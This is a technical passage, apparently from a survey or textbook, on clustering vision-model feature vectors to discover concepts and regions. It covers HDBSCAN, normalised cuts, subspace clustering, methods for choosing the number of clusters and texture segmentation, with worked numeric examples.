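Vielhaben and colleagues applied HDBSCAN to four transformers with the same architecture but different training: a supervised classifier, CLIP, the original DINO, and a model trained to fill in missing pixels. They took a quarter of the ImageNet training images, averaged the patch vectors in 4-by-4 blocks, and kept one block per image, favouring blocks near the centre. This gave 315,770 768-dimensional vectors for each layer. They used UMAP to reduce these to 50 dimensions, which they call the practical limit for HDBSCAN, and set the minimum cluster size to 50.

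They chose this method because they define a concept as a manifold, a surface that can curve. For example, the vectors for wheels might change gradually with viewing angle and form an arc. A vector at one end could then be closer to another concept's centroid than to the middle of its own arc.

The clustering methods were compared by how often neighbouring layers of a model had the most similar concepts, which was assumed to be the correct result. K-means was given the number of clusters that HDBSCAN had found.

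| Share of layers most similar to a neighbour | Supervised | CLIP | DINO | Missing pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch vectors, k-means | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Patch vectors, HDBSCAN | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Class tokens, k-means | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Class tokens, HDBSCAN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For patch vectors, the two methods tied in two models and differed by about one layer in the others. This is weak evidence that curved clusters matter for patches, though the evidence is stronger for class tokens. The test also measures only whether the clusters give a sensible comparison between layers, so it gives little evidence about whether people can name them.

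HDBSCAN labelled a rather high share of vectors as noise, though a smaller share in later layers. Vielhaben and colleagues suspect that some of these vectors belong to concepts they sampled too thinly, because UMAP and HDBSCAN could not handle a larger pool. Two runs with different starting points scored about 0.84 for agreement in the late layers of most models. This score is a soft version of the Rand index without a correction for chance, so it may overstate the agreement.

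The paper's main finding is that supervised training produces less organised concepts. In the second-to-last layer, the other three models kept dogs and their relatives together, while the supervised model scattered related concepts. But from the eighth layer on, UMAP distorted distances in the supervised model much more than in earlier layers. Vielhaben and colleagues say the model's clusters in these later layers are less trustworthy, because they looked well separated after the reduction but were not very repeatable. Some of the apparent disorder may therefore come from UMAP.

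### Affinity graphs and the normalised cut

Graph methods start from an affinity matrix W, in which the entry wᵢⱼ measures how similar vectors i and j are. Each vector is a node, and each affinity is the weight of an edge. A common choice of affinity is cosine similarity with negative values set to zero. Another is exp(−distance²/2s²), where s sets how quickly affinity falls with distance. Graph methods can group points that are connected by a chain of strong edges, so they can separate a ring of points from a blob inside it, which k-means can't do.

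The plain cut between two groups is the total weight of the edges that connect them. Minimising it tends to split off single nodes, because a node with few links is cheap to remove. The normalised cut divides by the volume of each side, which is the sum of the weights of all edges at each of its nodes:

Ncut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(A, B)/vol(B)

Suppose five nodes form a chain with edge weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Adding up the edge weights at each node gives 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total volume of 4.0.

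| Cut after node | Plain cut | Volumes | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 3.1 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 and 2.0 | **0.20** |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.0 and 1.0 | 1.07 |
| 4 | **0.1** | 3.9 and 0.1 | 1.03 |

Minimising the plain cut isolates the last node. That split has a high normalised cut, because the removed edge is the node's only connection and so accounts for its whole volume. The middle split has a lower normalised cut and keeps both strong links.

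Nazi, Hang and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Clustering by Learning to Optimize Expected Normalized Cuts*, note that finding the best normalised cut is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version. Instead of placing each node on one side, it gives node i any number yᵢ, and minimises

Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)² / Σ dᵢ yᵢ²

where the top sum covers each edge once and dᵢ is the sum of the weights at node i. The condition Σ dᵢyᵢ = 0 rules out giving every node the same number. Strongly linked nodes get similar numbers, because differences between them are costly.

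The solution is an eigenvector, a vector that satisfies (D − W)y = λDy for some number λ, where D is a matrix with the dᵢ on its diagonal. The constant vector has λ = 0, so spectral clustering uses the eigenvector with the next smallest λ. For the chain, this is approximately (1.00, 0.82, −0.78, −1.01, −1.22), with λ = 0.18. Cutting where the sign changes gives the middle split, which has a normalised cut of 0.20. No split can have a normalised cut below 0.18.

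To find k clusters, spectral clustering usually takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues λ, describes each node by its k entries in them, and runs k-means on the resulting vectors. K-means works better on these vectors because strongly linked nodes are close together. The analyst still has to choose k.

### Where graph methods fail

The normalised cut favours groups of similar volume, so it can miss small objects. Suppose a sky covers a 14 by 14 grid of patches, with an affinity of 1 between patches that share a side. A bird covers 2 by 2 patches away from the border, and its links to the sky have affinity w. Cutting the sky down the middle removes 14 links and gives a normalised cut value of about 0.08. Separating the bird removes only 8 weaker links, but the bird's volume is so small that this gives a lower value only when w is below about 0.08. At w = 0.2, the method would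 still cut the sky in half, even though the bird is clearly different from the sky.

The result also depends on how the analyst calculates the affinity between patches. If the distance scale s is too large, every patch is linked to every other, and if it is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces. A run of patches that changes gradually from one object to another can also connect the two objects in the graph.

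Ina and colleagues show that spectral clustering tends to collect outliers in one cluster when k is one more than the number of real clusters. Their analysis requires the average affinity within real clusters to be more than twice that of all other links. If k equals the number of real clusters, outliers can take up a cluster needed for a real one.

Memory limits how many vectors spectral clustering can handle. An affinity matrix for 196 patches has only 38,416 entries, but one for the 315,770 vectors in the HDBSCAN study would have about 100 billion, or roughly 400 gigabytes at four bytes each. Linking each vector only to its nearest neighbours or clustering a sample reduces the memory needed. Plain spectral clustering also has no rule for assigning new vectors to clusters. Nazi and colleagues address both problems by training a small network to output cluster memberships that minimise the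 expected normalised cut on random batches.

### Concepts as planes

Subspace clustering groups vectors that lie on the same low-dimensional plane through the origin, even if they are far apart. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) argue that a concept such as a basketball shirt varies too much for a single direction to describe it. A plane with several dimensions could include shirts of many colours.

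The method tries to write each vector as a weighted sum of a few others, which is known as self-expression. Take these five vectors:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (1, 1, 0), b₁ = (0, 0, 1), b₂ = (0, 0, 2)

The vector a₁ is equally far from a₂ and b₁, so distance gives no reason to group it with one rather than the other. But a₃ = a₁ + a₂, and any combination that includes b₁ or b₂ would be longer. Similarly, b₂ = 2b₁. The weights therefore connect the three a vectors, which share a plane, and separately connect the two b vectors, which share a line.

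SSCCD turns this idea into clusters in five steps:

1. Sample feature vectors from the chosen images.
2. Find a sparse matrix C of weights that rebuilds each vector from the others, without letting any vector use itself.
3. Remove outliers, using the total size of each vector's weights, and fit C again.
4. Use |C| + |Cᵀ| as the affinity matrix, and run spectral clustering on it.
5. Run PCA on each cluster, estimate how many dimensions it really has, and keep that many components as the concept's plane.

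In the example, a₁ = a₃ − a₂, so every pair of the a vectors gets an affinity of 1 + 1 = 2. The pair of b vectors gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and all other affinities are zero. With real vectors, the fit is approximate, and a penalty on the weights keeps most of them at or near zero.

The original sparse subspace method is too slow for large datasets. SSCCD uses a faster version called elastic net subspace clustering, which also tolerates noise. Orthogonal matching pursuit scales well too, but is more sensitive to noise and doesn't allow the same outlier removal.

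To locate a concept in a new image, SSCCD measures the angle between each feature vector and the concept's plane. For example, the vector (3, 0, 4) has length 5, and its projection onto the plane containing the a vectors has length 3. The cosine of the angle is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, and the angle is about 53 degrees. Doubling the vector doesn't change the angle, so the method doesn't account for how strongly a feature is present.

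On basketball photographs, SSCCD found groups that the researchers identified as shirts, heads, the ball, and the gym's floor and walls. Single directions from PCA were less consistent and missed the ball. For police vans, the most relevant concepts in a VGG-16 network were the livery and the windows. The livery scored 8.0, compared with 0.5 for the street. This low score for the street agrees with the earlier finding that asphalt mattered little to a classifier's prediction of this class. A ResNet-50 also had a separate concept for the emergency lights.

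### How many planes a classifier needs

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, by Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), adds a way to measure how much of a classifier's decision the planes cover. It applies where the model averages its last feature vectors and multiplies the result by a weight vector w for each class. The completeness score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to all the concept planes. If w = (3, 4) and the concepts cover only the first axis, then w⊥ = (0, 4) and η = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

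The researchers counted the concepts each method needed to reach η = 0.5 on a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure, and averaged the counts over ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | Concepts needed | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| K-means, then a plane for each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

PCA needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, so Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is more concise. MCD needs fewer concepts because each one spans many dimensions, but it uses more dimensions in total. Multiplying the average number of concepts by the average number of dimensions per concept gives about 212 dimensions for sparse subspace clustering, 202 for k-means and 147 for PCA. Having fewer concepts is still an advantage if a person can recognise each one as a single thing. Vielhaben and colleagues judged by eye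 that the subspace concepts were easier to tell apart than the broad ones from k-means, but they did not test this with other people.

They also removed the image areas for each concept, starting with the most relevant, and filled the gaps from the surroundings. Among the methods that found more than one relevant concept, accuracy fell fastest with sparse subspace clustering. ACE was at a disadvantage in this test because it gives each concept a single importance score for a whole class, while MCD can rank the concepts differently for each image. Comparing sparse subspace clustering with k-means is fairer because both used the same relevance calculation.

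The number of planes needed also depends on how the model was trained. For station wagons (ImageNet's "beach wagon"), five concepts reached η = 0.89 in the original ResNet-50 but only 0.49 in the version with improved training. Using five for both would miss much more of what the newer model uses.

Subspace clustering fails when its planes describe the data poorly. A curved concept may need several planes, and two concepts that share directions can have strong affinities with each other. Each plane also needs enough vectors to rebuild one another, at least 45 for a plane with 44 dimensions, and a rare concept could easily have fewer.

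### Comparing the methods

For one image with a few hundred patches, computing time rarely matters, so a graph method is a reasonable alternative when k-means returns mixed regions. A diagonal mixture after PCA is simpler when groups differ mainly in spread. For a large pool, k-means is usually the practical starting point, and HDBSCAN is most useful when the analyst wants to leave some vectors unassigned. In the table, n is the number of vectors, d is their length and k is the number of clusters.

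| Method | Assumed shape | Needs k? | How the work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Round, with similar spread | Yes | n × k × d per pass |
| Gaussian mixture, diagonal | Ellipses parallel to the axes | Yes | n × k × d per pass |
| Gaussian mixture, full | Ellipses at any angle | Yes | n × k × d² per pass, plus k × d³ for the covariances |
| Student-t mixture | Ellipses with distant outliers | Yes | Same as the matching Gaussian mixture |
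| Mean shift | Dense area around one peak | No, but needs a window radius | n² × d per pass |
| HDBSCAN | Dense area of any shape, surrounded by sparser ones | No, but needs a minimum cluster size | Up to n² × d |
| Normalised cut | Any shape with strong internal links, and similar volumes | Yes | n² affinities, or fewer with a neighbour graph |
| SSCCD and MCD | Flat planes through the origin | Yes, or an estimate from the eigenvalues | Up to n² weights, plus spectral clustering |

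## Deciding how many clusters to keep

K-means, mixture models and spectral clustering all require the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The right number depends on how finely the analyst wants to describe the images. In photographs of animals, a small k might give one cluster per animal, a larger k might separate heads from legs, and an even larger one might isolate eyes.

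The model also limits which levels of detail are available. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) clustered patch vectors from everyday photographs, first with 27 clusters, one per label category, and then with 97. With 97 clusters, the large version of DINOv2 with registers grouped faces, necks and legs across species, while the base version still formed clusters mainly by kind of animal, such as cats, bears and elephants. Raising k therefore doesn't guarantee finer parts, because k-means can only split along differences that the vectors contain.

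### The elbow

The squared error of the best k-means grouping falls as k grows and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster, so we can't choose k by minimising the error. The elbow method plots the error against k and picks the point where the curve bends, after which extra clusters reduce the error much less. The table uses the five hedge patches (−8, −4, 0, 4, 8) and three van patches (11, 12, 13) from the earlier example.

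| k | Lowest squared error | Fall from previous k | Error for evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 432 | | 432 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 346.8 | 108 |
| 3 | 30 | 55.2 | 48 |
| 4 | 18 | 12 | 27 |

The curve bends at k = 2, which is the correct number of clusters. But even with that number, k-means draws the border in the wrong place and puts the hedge patches at 4 and 8 in the van's cluster.

The bend isn't strong evidence for two clusters either. Points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, but their squared error falls in proportion to 1/k², as in the last column, and that curve also bends at 2.

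Schubert (2022) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that analysts should abandon the elbow method. The plot's two axes, the number of clusters k and the clustering error, measure unrelated things, so stretching one of them or plotting more values of k can move the apparent bend. High-dimensional data may have no visible bend at all. Schubert cites an estimate that the error for structureless data falls as 1/k^(2/d) in d dimensions. With 16 dimensions, 100 clusters would lower the error by only 44% compared with one cluster.

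The gap statistic replaces the judgement by eye with a simulated baseline:

Gap(k) = average of ln SSE′ₖ − ln SSEₖ

SSEₖ is the squared error with k clusters, and SSE′ₖ is the same error for evenly spread random data. The rule picks the smallest k at which adding another cluster would not raise the gap by more than the variation between simulations. In Schubert's tests, the rule found clusters in evenly spread points, and its answers for harder datasets changed from run to run.

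### Silhouette and variance ratio

The silhouette compares each vector's average distance to the rest of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1, and the analyst picks the k with the highest average. On the eight numbers, the k-means groupings average 0.61 for k = 2 and 0.55 for k = 3, so the highest average again gives the correct number. But the true grouping averages only 0.47. Its lowest-scoring member is the hedge patch at 8. That patch is on average 10 away from the other hedge patches and 4 away from the van, so s = (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. Like k-means, the silhouette gives low scores to varied groups that lie close to compact ones.

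The silhouette is undefined for k = 1, so it can't show that the data have no clusters. It is also slow because it uses the distance between every pair of vectors, and a pool of 196,000 vectors has about 19 billion pairs. A simplified version uses distances to centroids instead.

The variance ratio criterion uses squared errors, with n as the number of vectors:

VRC = [(SSE₁ − SSEₖ)/(k − 1)] / [SSEₖ/(n − k)]

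For the eight numbers, the score is 24.4, 33.5 and 30.7 at k = 2, 3 and 4. A search that stopped at k = 5 would choose three clusters, but one that continued to k = 7 would choose seven, with a score of 144. The score is less erratic for larger samples, but this example is a reason to repeat any search with a higher limit.

### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a mixture model for each number it has to estimate:

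BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores each fitted mixture using its likelihood and its number of parameters, and the number of clusters with the lowest score is kept. With BIC, unlike the silhouette, that number can be one.

Schubert compared these criteria on artificial data. Table cells with two numbers mark where the chosen k changed when he raised the upper limit on k from 50 to 100 for the dataset with 25 groups, or from 10 to 25 for the others. Kneedle is a formula that finds the elbow automatically.

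| Criterion | Three overlapping groups | 25 groups | Evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneedle | 3 or 5 | 8 or 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Silhouette | 3 | 21 | 4 |
| Variance ratio | 3 | 25 | 9 or 20 |
| BIC, original k-means version | 3 | 25 or 100 | 9 or 25 |
| BIC, corrected version | 3 | 25 | 1 |

The silhouette criterion gave 21 clusters because it merged groups that touched. Schubert also thinks 8 clusters can be a useful answer for the data with 25 groups, since the biggest structural improvement comes at 8 and the finest grouping at 25. He recommends the variance ratio, BIC or the gap statistic over the elbow, but warns that none can make up for badly prepared data.

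BIC assumes that the mixture describes the vectors reasonably well. If one group is curved, the mixture may need several components to cover it, and BIC will count each one as a separate cluster. BIC also treats the vectors as independent, although those from neighbouring patches are often nearly the same, so it tends to overstate the evidence for extra clusters.

### A choice at the search limit

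Ryo's mixtures of DINOv3 features show that a criterion can select a number of clusters without settling how many to keep. Using a strengthened version of BIC, his search chose 12 clusters for all five whole images he displayed. For enlarged crops, it chose 4 to 7 clusters when the crops measured 5% of the image's shorter side, and 5 to 9 when they measured 10%.

The score was lowest at twelve clusters, the largest number the search allowed, so the best number could be 13, 60 or higher. The analyst should extend the search until the score rises on both sides of the lowest point. If that never happens within a usable range, the mixture is probably the wrong model for these vectors.

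The BIC penalty is small enough that a large number of clusters can score best. With the vectors reduced to 16 components, each cluster's mean and full covariance take 152 parameters. The cluster weights add k − 1 more, because they must sum to 1, so the total is 153k − 1, or 1,835 at k = 12. Ryo fitted each mixture to at most 8,192 vectors. At that maximum, ordinary BIC adds about 1,379 (153 × ln 8,192) to the score for each extra cluster. A cluster offsets this penalty if it raises the log-likelihood by about 0.08 per vector on average.

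Ryo multiplied the penalty by four, which raises the required gain to 0.34 per vector. He chose this multiplier after looking at the images. The next table gives the results for the crop features on his 50 test images.

| Penalty multiplier | 5% crops, mean k | 5% crops, at the limit | 10% crops, mean k | 10% crops, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary BIC) | 11.1 | 48% | 11.9 | 96% |
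| 4 | 5.3 | 0% | 6.3 | 0% |
| 16 | 2.4 | 0% | 2.6 | 0% |
| 64 | 1.3 | 0% | 1.1 | 0% |

The range of 4 to 9 clusters therefore depends heavily on the multiplier and is not an independent count of structures in the images. The difference between whole images and crops is more informative, because the penalty was the same for both. With a multiplier of four, the whole-image features still reached the limit in 92% of the 50 images. Keeping only three components lowered that share to 42%, so the reduction step also affects the number of clusters.

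A choice at the lower limit is just as doubtful. Ryo also chose k for k-means with a silhouette rule that allowed 3 to 12 clusters and favoured numbers near 5. The median choice for the crop features was 3, the smallest number allowed.

### Gaps between eigenvalues

For spectral clustering, the eigenvalues of the affinity graph's Laplacian can suggest how many clusters to keep. A graph made of three unconnected pieces has three eigenvalues of zero, and weak links between the pieces raise two of them slightly. With the eigenvalues sorted from smallest to largest, the suggested number of clusters is the k with the largest gap λₖ₊₁ − λₖ. For eigenvalues of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.61 and 0.70, the largest gap is 0.56, after the third eigenvalue, so k = 3.

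Choosing the number of clusters by the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues works well when the groups are clearly separate. If the eigenvalues are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.31 and 0.41, the rule still returns 3, but the largest gap is 0.11 and the others are all 0.10. The eigenvalues also depend on the affinity's distance scale, so the analyst should check whether a different scale changes the answer.

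Ina and colleagues add that the rule does not account for outliers, which need their own cluster. They instead run the clustering with several values of k and score each result by the contrast between the real clusters and the outliers.

Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, choose the number of clusters, k, using the normalised cut instead of the eigenvalues. They keep the last k before the cut starts to rise sharply. If the cut is 0.10, 0.15, 0.80 and 1.40 for k = 2 to 5, the rule gives k = 3. In their simulation of two moving objects against a changing background, it gave three groups, as intended. It can't give fewer than two, and they note that no universal criterion exists.

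*A Training-Free Framework for Open-Vocabulary Image Segmentation and Recognition* (2025) sets the number of clusters, k, separately for each image. It uses the singular values of the image's features, which measure how much the features vary along each main direction. In the example shown, two of the four values of k gave fairly accurate outlines, which supports a range of k better than a single value.

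### Agreement between resampled runs

Another approach is to keep the k for which repeated runs produce similar clusters. The analyst draws two random samples of images, clusters each with the same k, and assigns each vector in a third set to its nearest centroid from each run. The ARI between the two groupings measures their agreement. The analyst averages the ARI over many pairs of samples and picks the k with the highest average, or the largest k whose average stays above a chosen level. It's best to sample whole images rather than individual patches, because patches from the same image are so alike that splitting them between the two samples would inflate the ARI.

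Different runs can produce the same wrong grouping. If an analyst leaves out each of the eight numbers in turn and runs k-means with k = 2 on the rest, six of the eight runs produce the same wrong groups. Leaving out −8 moves the patch at 4 back to the hedge, and leaving out 8 results in a tie between the wrong grouping and the correct one. The method also tends to favour a very small k, since most samples will produce the same coarse split, such as sky and ground.

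### Cutting a hierarchy

Agglomerative clustering produces a tree of merges, so the analyst can choose a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters, k, and keep the groups formed below that distance. Cuttano and colleagues use a threshold because the useful level of detail varies between tasks and images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) reports 16 to 128 regions per image from a threshold of 0.5 on DINOv3 features. At the resolution used, each image has only 196 patches, so with 128 regions the average region covers about 1.5 patches and summarises very little.

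A threshold doesn't carry over to a different model, layer or way of preparing the vectors. In an earlier example, centring alone changed the cosine similarity of two vectors from 0.98 to −1.

*An Overview on Clustering Methods* (2012) defines the lifetime of k as the range of thresholds that produces k clusters. The analyst can choose the k with the longest lifetime. Suppose a tree merges the eight numbers by the distance between the closest members of two groups. The van patches join at a distance of 1, the hedge patch at 8 joins them at 3, and everything else joins at 4. Apart from the single cluster, which lasts forever, six clusters have the longest lifetime, from 1 to 3. Choosing six puts the van patches in one cluster and each hedge patch in its own.

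HDBSCAN also selects groups from a hierarchy, and it can estimate their number quite well when the groups are distinct. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* describes 1,200 runs on DINOv3 features after t-SNE, with 5 to 30 species per run. The estimates rose with the true number of species, but for 30 species of mammals they averaged 37.5, a larger overestimate than for birds. Every run used a minimum cluster size of 15, and a different minimum could change the count.

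### Numbers fixed by hand

Many analysts set the number of clusters, k, by hand, and their choices differ by a factor of thousands because they use the clusters for different purposes. Ryo divided the DINOv3 features of a single image into 6 clusters for his main comparison of borders, with 12 as a check, and describes the choice of 6 as subjective. Yu and colleagues used 6 clusters across a whole dataset of six kinds of animal, which suits a comparison with labels but leaves no clusters for parts of the animals.

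Finding parts takes more clusters. Wang and colleagues used about 200 per type of vehicle because a single part often needed several. *REDI* uses 512 visual words to build a shared vocabulary for a varied collection of images. Le Hir and colleagues used 250 clusters, an arbitrary number, to shrink their data before spectral clustering, and did not interpret each cluster as an object. Kim and colleagues used 16,384 for the last stage of a ResNet-50 because they aimed for accurate reconstruction. That is too many to inspect, so an analyst has to select the clusters that matter for a given image or class.

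Keeping ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 10,000 concepts, many of them near-duplicates, such as white fur in both white wolves and Samoyeds. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) therefore discards concepts with little influence on the classifier and clusters the rest again across classes.

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) chooses k by how well the clusters predict the model's answers. It clusters the activations in several layers, describes each image by its sequence of clusters, and trains a separate classifier to predict the model's answer from that sequence. It then picks the smallest k at which the classifier's accuracy levels off. In a test on a model that told cats from dogs by a red or blue patch added to the images, the four layers had 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters. Three of the 24 possible sequences covered 9,997 of 10,000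 images, one mostly red, one mostly blue and one with mixed colours. One more cluster in each layer would have allowed 108 sequences. The point where accuracy levels off is another kind of elbow, but accuracy is easier to interpret than squared error and relates directly to what the analyst wants to explain.

### Over-clustering and merging

Over-clustering means setting k too high on purpose and merging clusters afterwards. Several small round clusters can cover a long or curved group that k-means would otherwise cut badly. But merging can only remove borders between clusters, so the initial clustering has to draw every border that matters.

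*Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (2026) divides bird photographs into many small regions with a watershed, then merges regions with similar DINO features. It measures the two steps separately. With 16 parts, merging raised the adjusted Rand index (ARI) from 43.9 to 45.8 out of 100. An older patch-based method scored 35.1, so most of the improvement came from the watershed's borders.

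Merging can also undo the benefit of a high k. For the eight numbers, one of the best k-means groupings with k = 4 is {−8, −4}, {0, 4}, {8} and {11, 12, 13}, which isolates the van. But the two closest centroids are 8 and 12, so merging by distance puts the hedge patch at 8 back with the van. A better merging rule needs information that k-means doesn't use, such as each cluster's spread or names that a person has given to the clusters.

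Signs of too many clusters include near-identical centroids, clusters whose members all come from one image, and a plain wall split into bands or scattered spots. After merging, a cluster that covers most of the pool is suspect, because a chain of intermediate clusters may have joined unrelated things. Checking the members farthest from its centroid will usually show this sooner than checking the nearest ones.

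### Learned numbers of groups

Some networks learn to form groups during training. In slot attention, the network has a fixed number of vectors, called slots, and each represents part of the image. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports tests with 2 to 15 slots on simulated robot tasks. With 2 slots, separate objects shared a slot. With 8 slots, only 4 were distinct, and with 11 or 15, only 7 were. The duplicates barely hurt task performance because a later step selected the most informative slots. But the model sometimes kept several objects in one slot even when there were more slots than objects.

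Recent methods start with a fixed number of slots and remove the ones they don't need. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes removing slots whose average attention is close to zero, but two slots that cover the same object could both remain. *MetaSlot* (2025) matches every slot to a learned set of prototypes, removes slots that repeat a match, and refines the rest. Two similar dogs could match the same prototype, though, and the method might then remove the slot for one of them.

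Both methods can lower the number of slots but can't raise it. If every slot stays in use on a crowded image, the count has the same problem as Ryo's 12 clusters, and the analyst should retrain the model with more slots.

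## Recovering boundaries between textures

Suppose the left half of a 128 by 128 pixel image has vertical black and white stripes, each 4 pixels wide, and the right half has the same stripes running horizontally. The border between the halves is a texture-defined boundary, where the pattern changes although the average colour and brightness may not. A person sees this border at once, but k-means on pixel values with k = 2 puts the black pixels in one cluster and the white pixels in the other. The black cluster covers half of each side, so its IoU with the left half is only 1/3, and the ARI of the grouping is about 0. SLIC has similar trouble because it follows colour edges, and nearly all the colour edges here are the edges of single stripes.

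### Pooling orientation responses

An analyst can find the border between vertical and horizontal stripes by clustering pixels on orientation instead of brightness. One filter measures how much the brightness changes from left to right at each pixel, and another measures the change from top to bottom. Vertical stripes produce a strong response in the left-to-right filter, but only at their edges. In the middle of a stripe, both responses are zero whichever way it runs. The analyst therefore averages the responses over a window around each pixel, after squaring them so that positive and negative ones don't cancel. After scaling, a window full of vertical stripes gives (1, 0) and a window full of horizontal stripes gives (0, 1), which k-means separates easily.

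Pooling blurs the boundary because a window w pixels wide mixes the two textures at every position within about w/2 of the border. For example, a 16-pixel window centred 4 pixels to the left of the border covers 12 columns of vertical stripes and 4 of horizontal ones, which gives (0.75, 0.25). K-means still assigns this position to the left side, so a long, straight border can end up in the right place.

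Corners and thin regions are harder to recover. When a window is centred on the corner of a square region, the region fills only a quarter of the window, so k-means cuts the corner off. A strip 6 pixels wide fills at most 6/16, or 37.5%, of the window, so k-means merges it with its surroundings. If k is too high, positions whose windows contain more than one texture can form their own cluster, which looks like a narrow region along the border.

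A smaller window reduces the blur but may miss the pattern. A 3-pixel window can fit inside a 4-pixel stripe and contain no edges. To give steady values, the window should cover at least one full repeat of the pattern, which is 8 pixels here.

The 14- or 16-pixel patches of a vision transformer limit how precisely clustering can locate the border between two textures. If the border runs 5 pixels inside a 16-pixel patch, assigning the whole patch to one cluster moves the border by at least 5 pixels. Upsampling can produce a finer outline, but an upsampler guided by colour may trace the edge of a stripe instead of the border between the textures.

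### Filter banks and textons

Two filters are enough for stripes, but most textures need more. A filter bank contains filters for several orientations and sizes. For example, six orientations at four sizes give each pixel 24 numbers. According to *Some Theory for Texture Segmentation* (Zheng, 2020), the basic procedure of extracting local features and then clustering them has stayed essentially the same for decades. The filters used to compute the features have changed a lot, from Gabor filters (small striped patterns that fade out at the edges) and wavelets to the learned filters of convolutional networks.

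Averaging the responses can make different textures look the same. In a basket weave made of small blocks of vertical and horizontal stripes, the two filters above might give (1, 0) at half of the pixels and (0, 1) at the other half, for an average of (0.5, 0.5). Diagonal stripes that give (0.5, 0.5) at every pixel have the same average, so clustering the averages cannot separate the two textures.

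Textons solve this by clustering before pooling. The analyst runs k-means on the filter responses of single pixels and treats each centroid as a texton, a typical small piece of pattern. Every pixel gets the label of its nearest texton, and a histogram of the labels in a window describes the texture there. With one texton each for vertical, horizontal and diagonal, the histogram is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the basket weave and (0, 0, 1) for the diagonal stripes. A second clustering groups the windows by their histograms. The analyst must choose the numbers of textons and regions, and the histograms blur borders just as averages do.

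### Merging textures by coding length

*Segmentation of Natural Images by Texture and Boundary Compression* (Mobahi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes a method from around 2010 that uses raw colours instead of a filter bank. The method takes the colours in a 7 by 7 window around each pixel, which gives 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, and reduces these to 8 with PCA. The paper cites an earlier finding that filter banks give similar segmentations but take more computation.

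Their method models each region's windows as one Gaussian and looks for the segmentation that would take the fewest bits to store. For a region of N pixels with windows w pixels wide, the texture takes about

(D/2 + N/2w²) log₂ det(I + (D/ε²)Σ) + (D/2) log₂(1 + ‖μ‖²/ε²)

bits. Here D is the number of features, μ and Σ are their mean and covariance, and ε is the distortion, or how much error the stored version may contain. The N/w² term counts only windows that don't overlap, so the method doesn't pay for the same pixels several times.

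The method also uses bits to encode the border. It stores the border as a series of steps and records how much each step turns from the last. In human-drawn outlines, 58.5% of steps continue straight ahead, so a straight step takes 0.77 bits. A 45-degree turn in the more common direction takes 2.4 bits, so smooth borders need fewer bits than ragged ones.

Suppose two adjacent square regions are each 70 pixels wide and have two features with zero mean. Set ε² = 2, so that D/ε² = 1. The features have variances of 15 and 0 in the left region, and 0 and 15 in the right. The determinant for each region is (1 + 15)(1 + 0) = 16, and its base-2 logarithm is 4. Each region holds 100 windows and takes (1 + 50) × 4 = 204 bits, or 408 for both. If the regions were merged, both variances would be 7.5, the determinant would be 8.5² = 72.25, and the texture would take 101 × 6.17, or about 624 bits. Merging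 would therefore add about 216 bits for texture and save only 54 by removing the 70-pixel border, so the regions stay separate even though their means are identical.

If the squares are only 14 pixels wide, the result changes and the method merges them. Each square then holds only 4 windows, so merging the squares adds about 7 bits to the description of the texture but saves 11 bits on the border. The method can therefore lose a small region with a clearly different texture.

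The method starts from about 200 superpixels and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair whose merger saves the most bits, until no merger saves any. It estimates each region's mean and covariance only from windows that lie entirely inside the region, which keeps neighbouring textures out of the estimate. Regions too small for a 7-pixel window use smaller windows, down to a single pixel. Like any merging method, it will miss a texture boundary that runs through one of its starting superpixels.

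A larger distortion gives fewer, coarser regions. Mobahi and colleagues predict a suitable distortion for each image from its contrast at four scales, using a formula fitted to human segmentations. The level of detail therefore depends on human labels, although computing the coding length does not require them.

### Scoring a border against human outlines

The boundary F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and boundary recall (R), the same two measures that researchers use for superpixel borders:

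F = 2PR/(P + R)

Suppose a person draws an outline with 400 boundary pixels, and a method draws 600, of which 300 match. Precision is 300/600 = 0.5, recall is 300/400 = 0.75, and F is 0.6. In the striped image, clustering by brightness draws about 3,900 pixels of stripe edges, while the real border is 128 pixels long. Even if it found the whole border, precision would be about 0.03 and F about 0.06.

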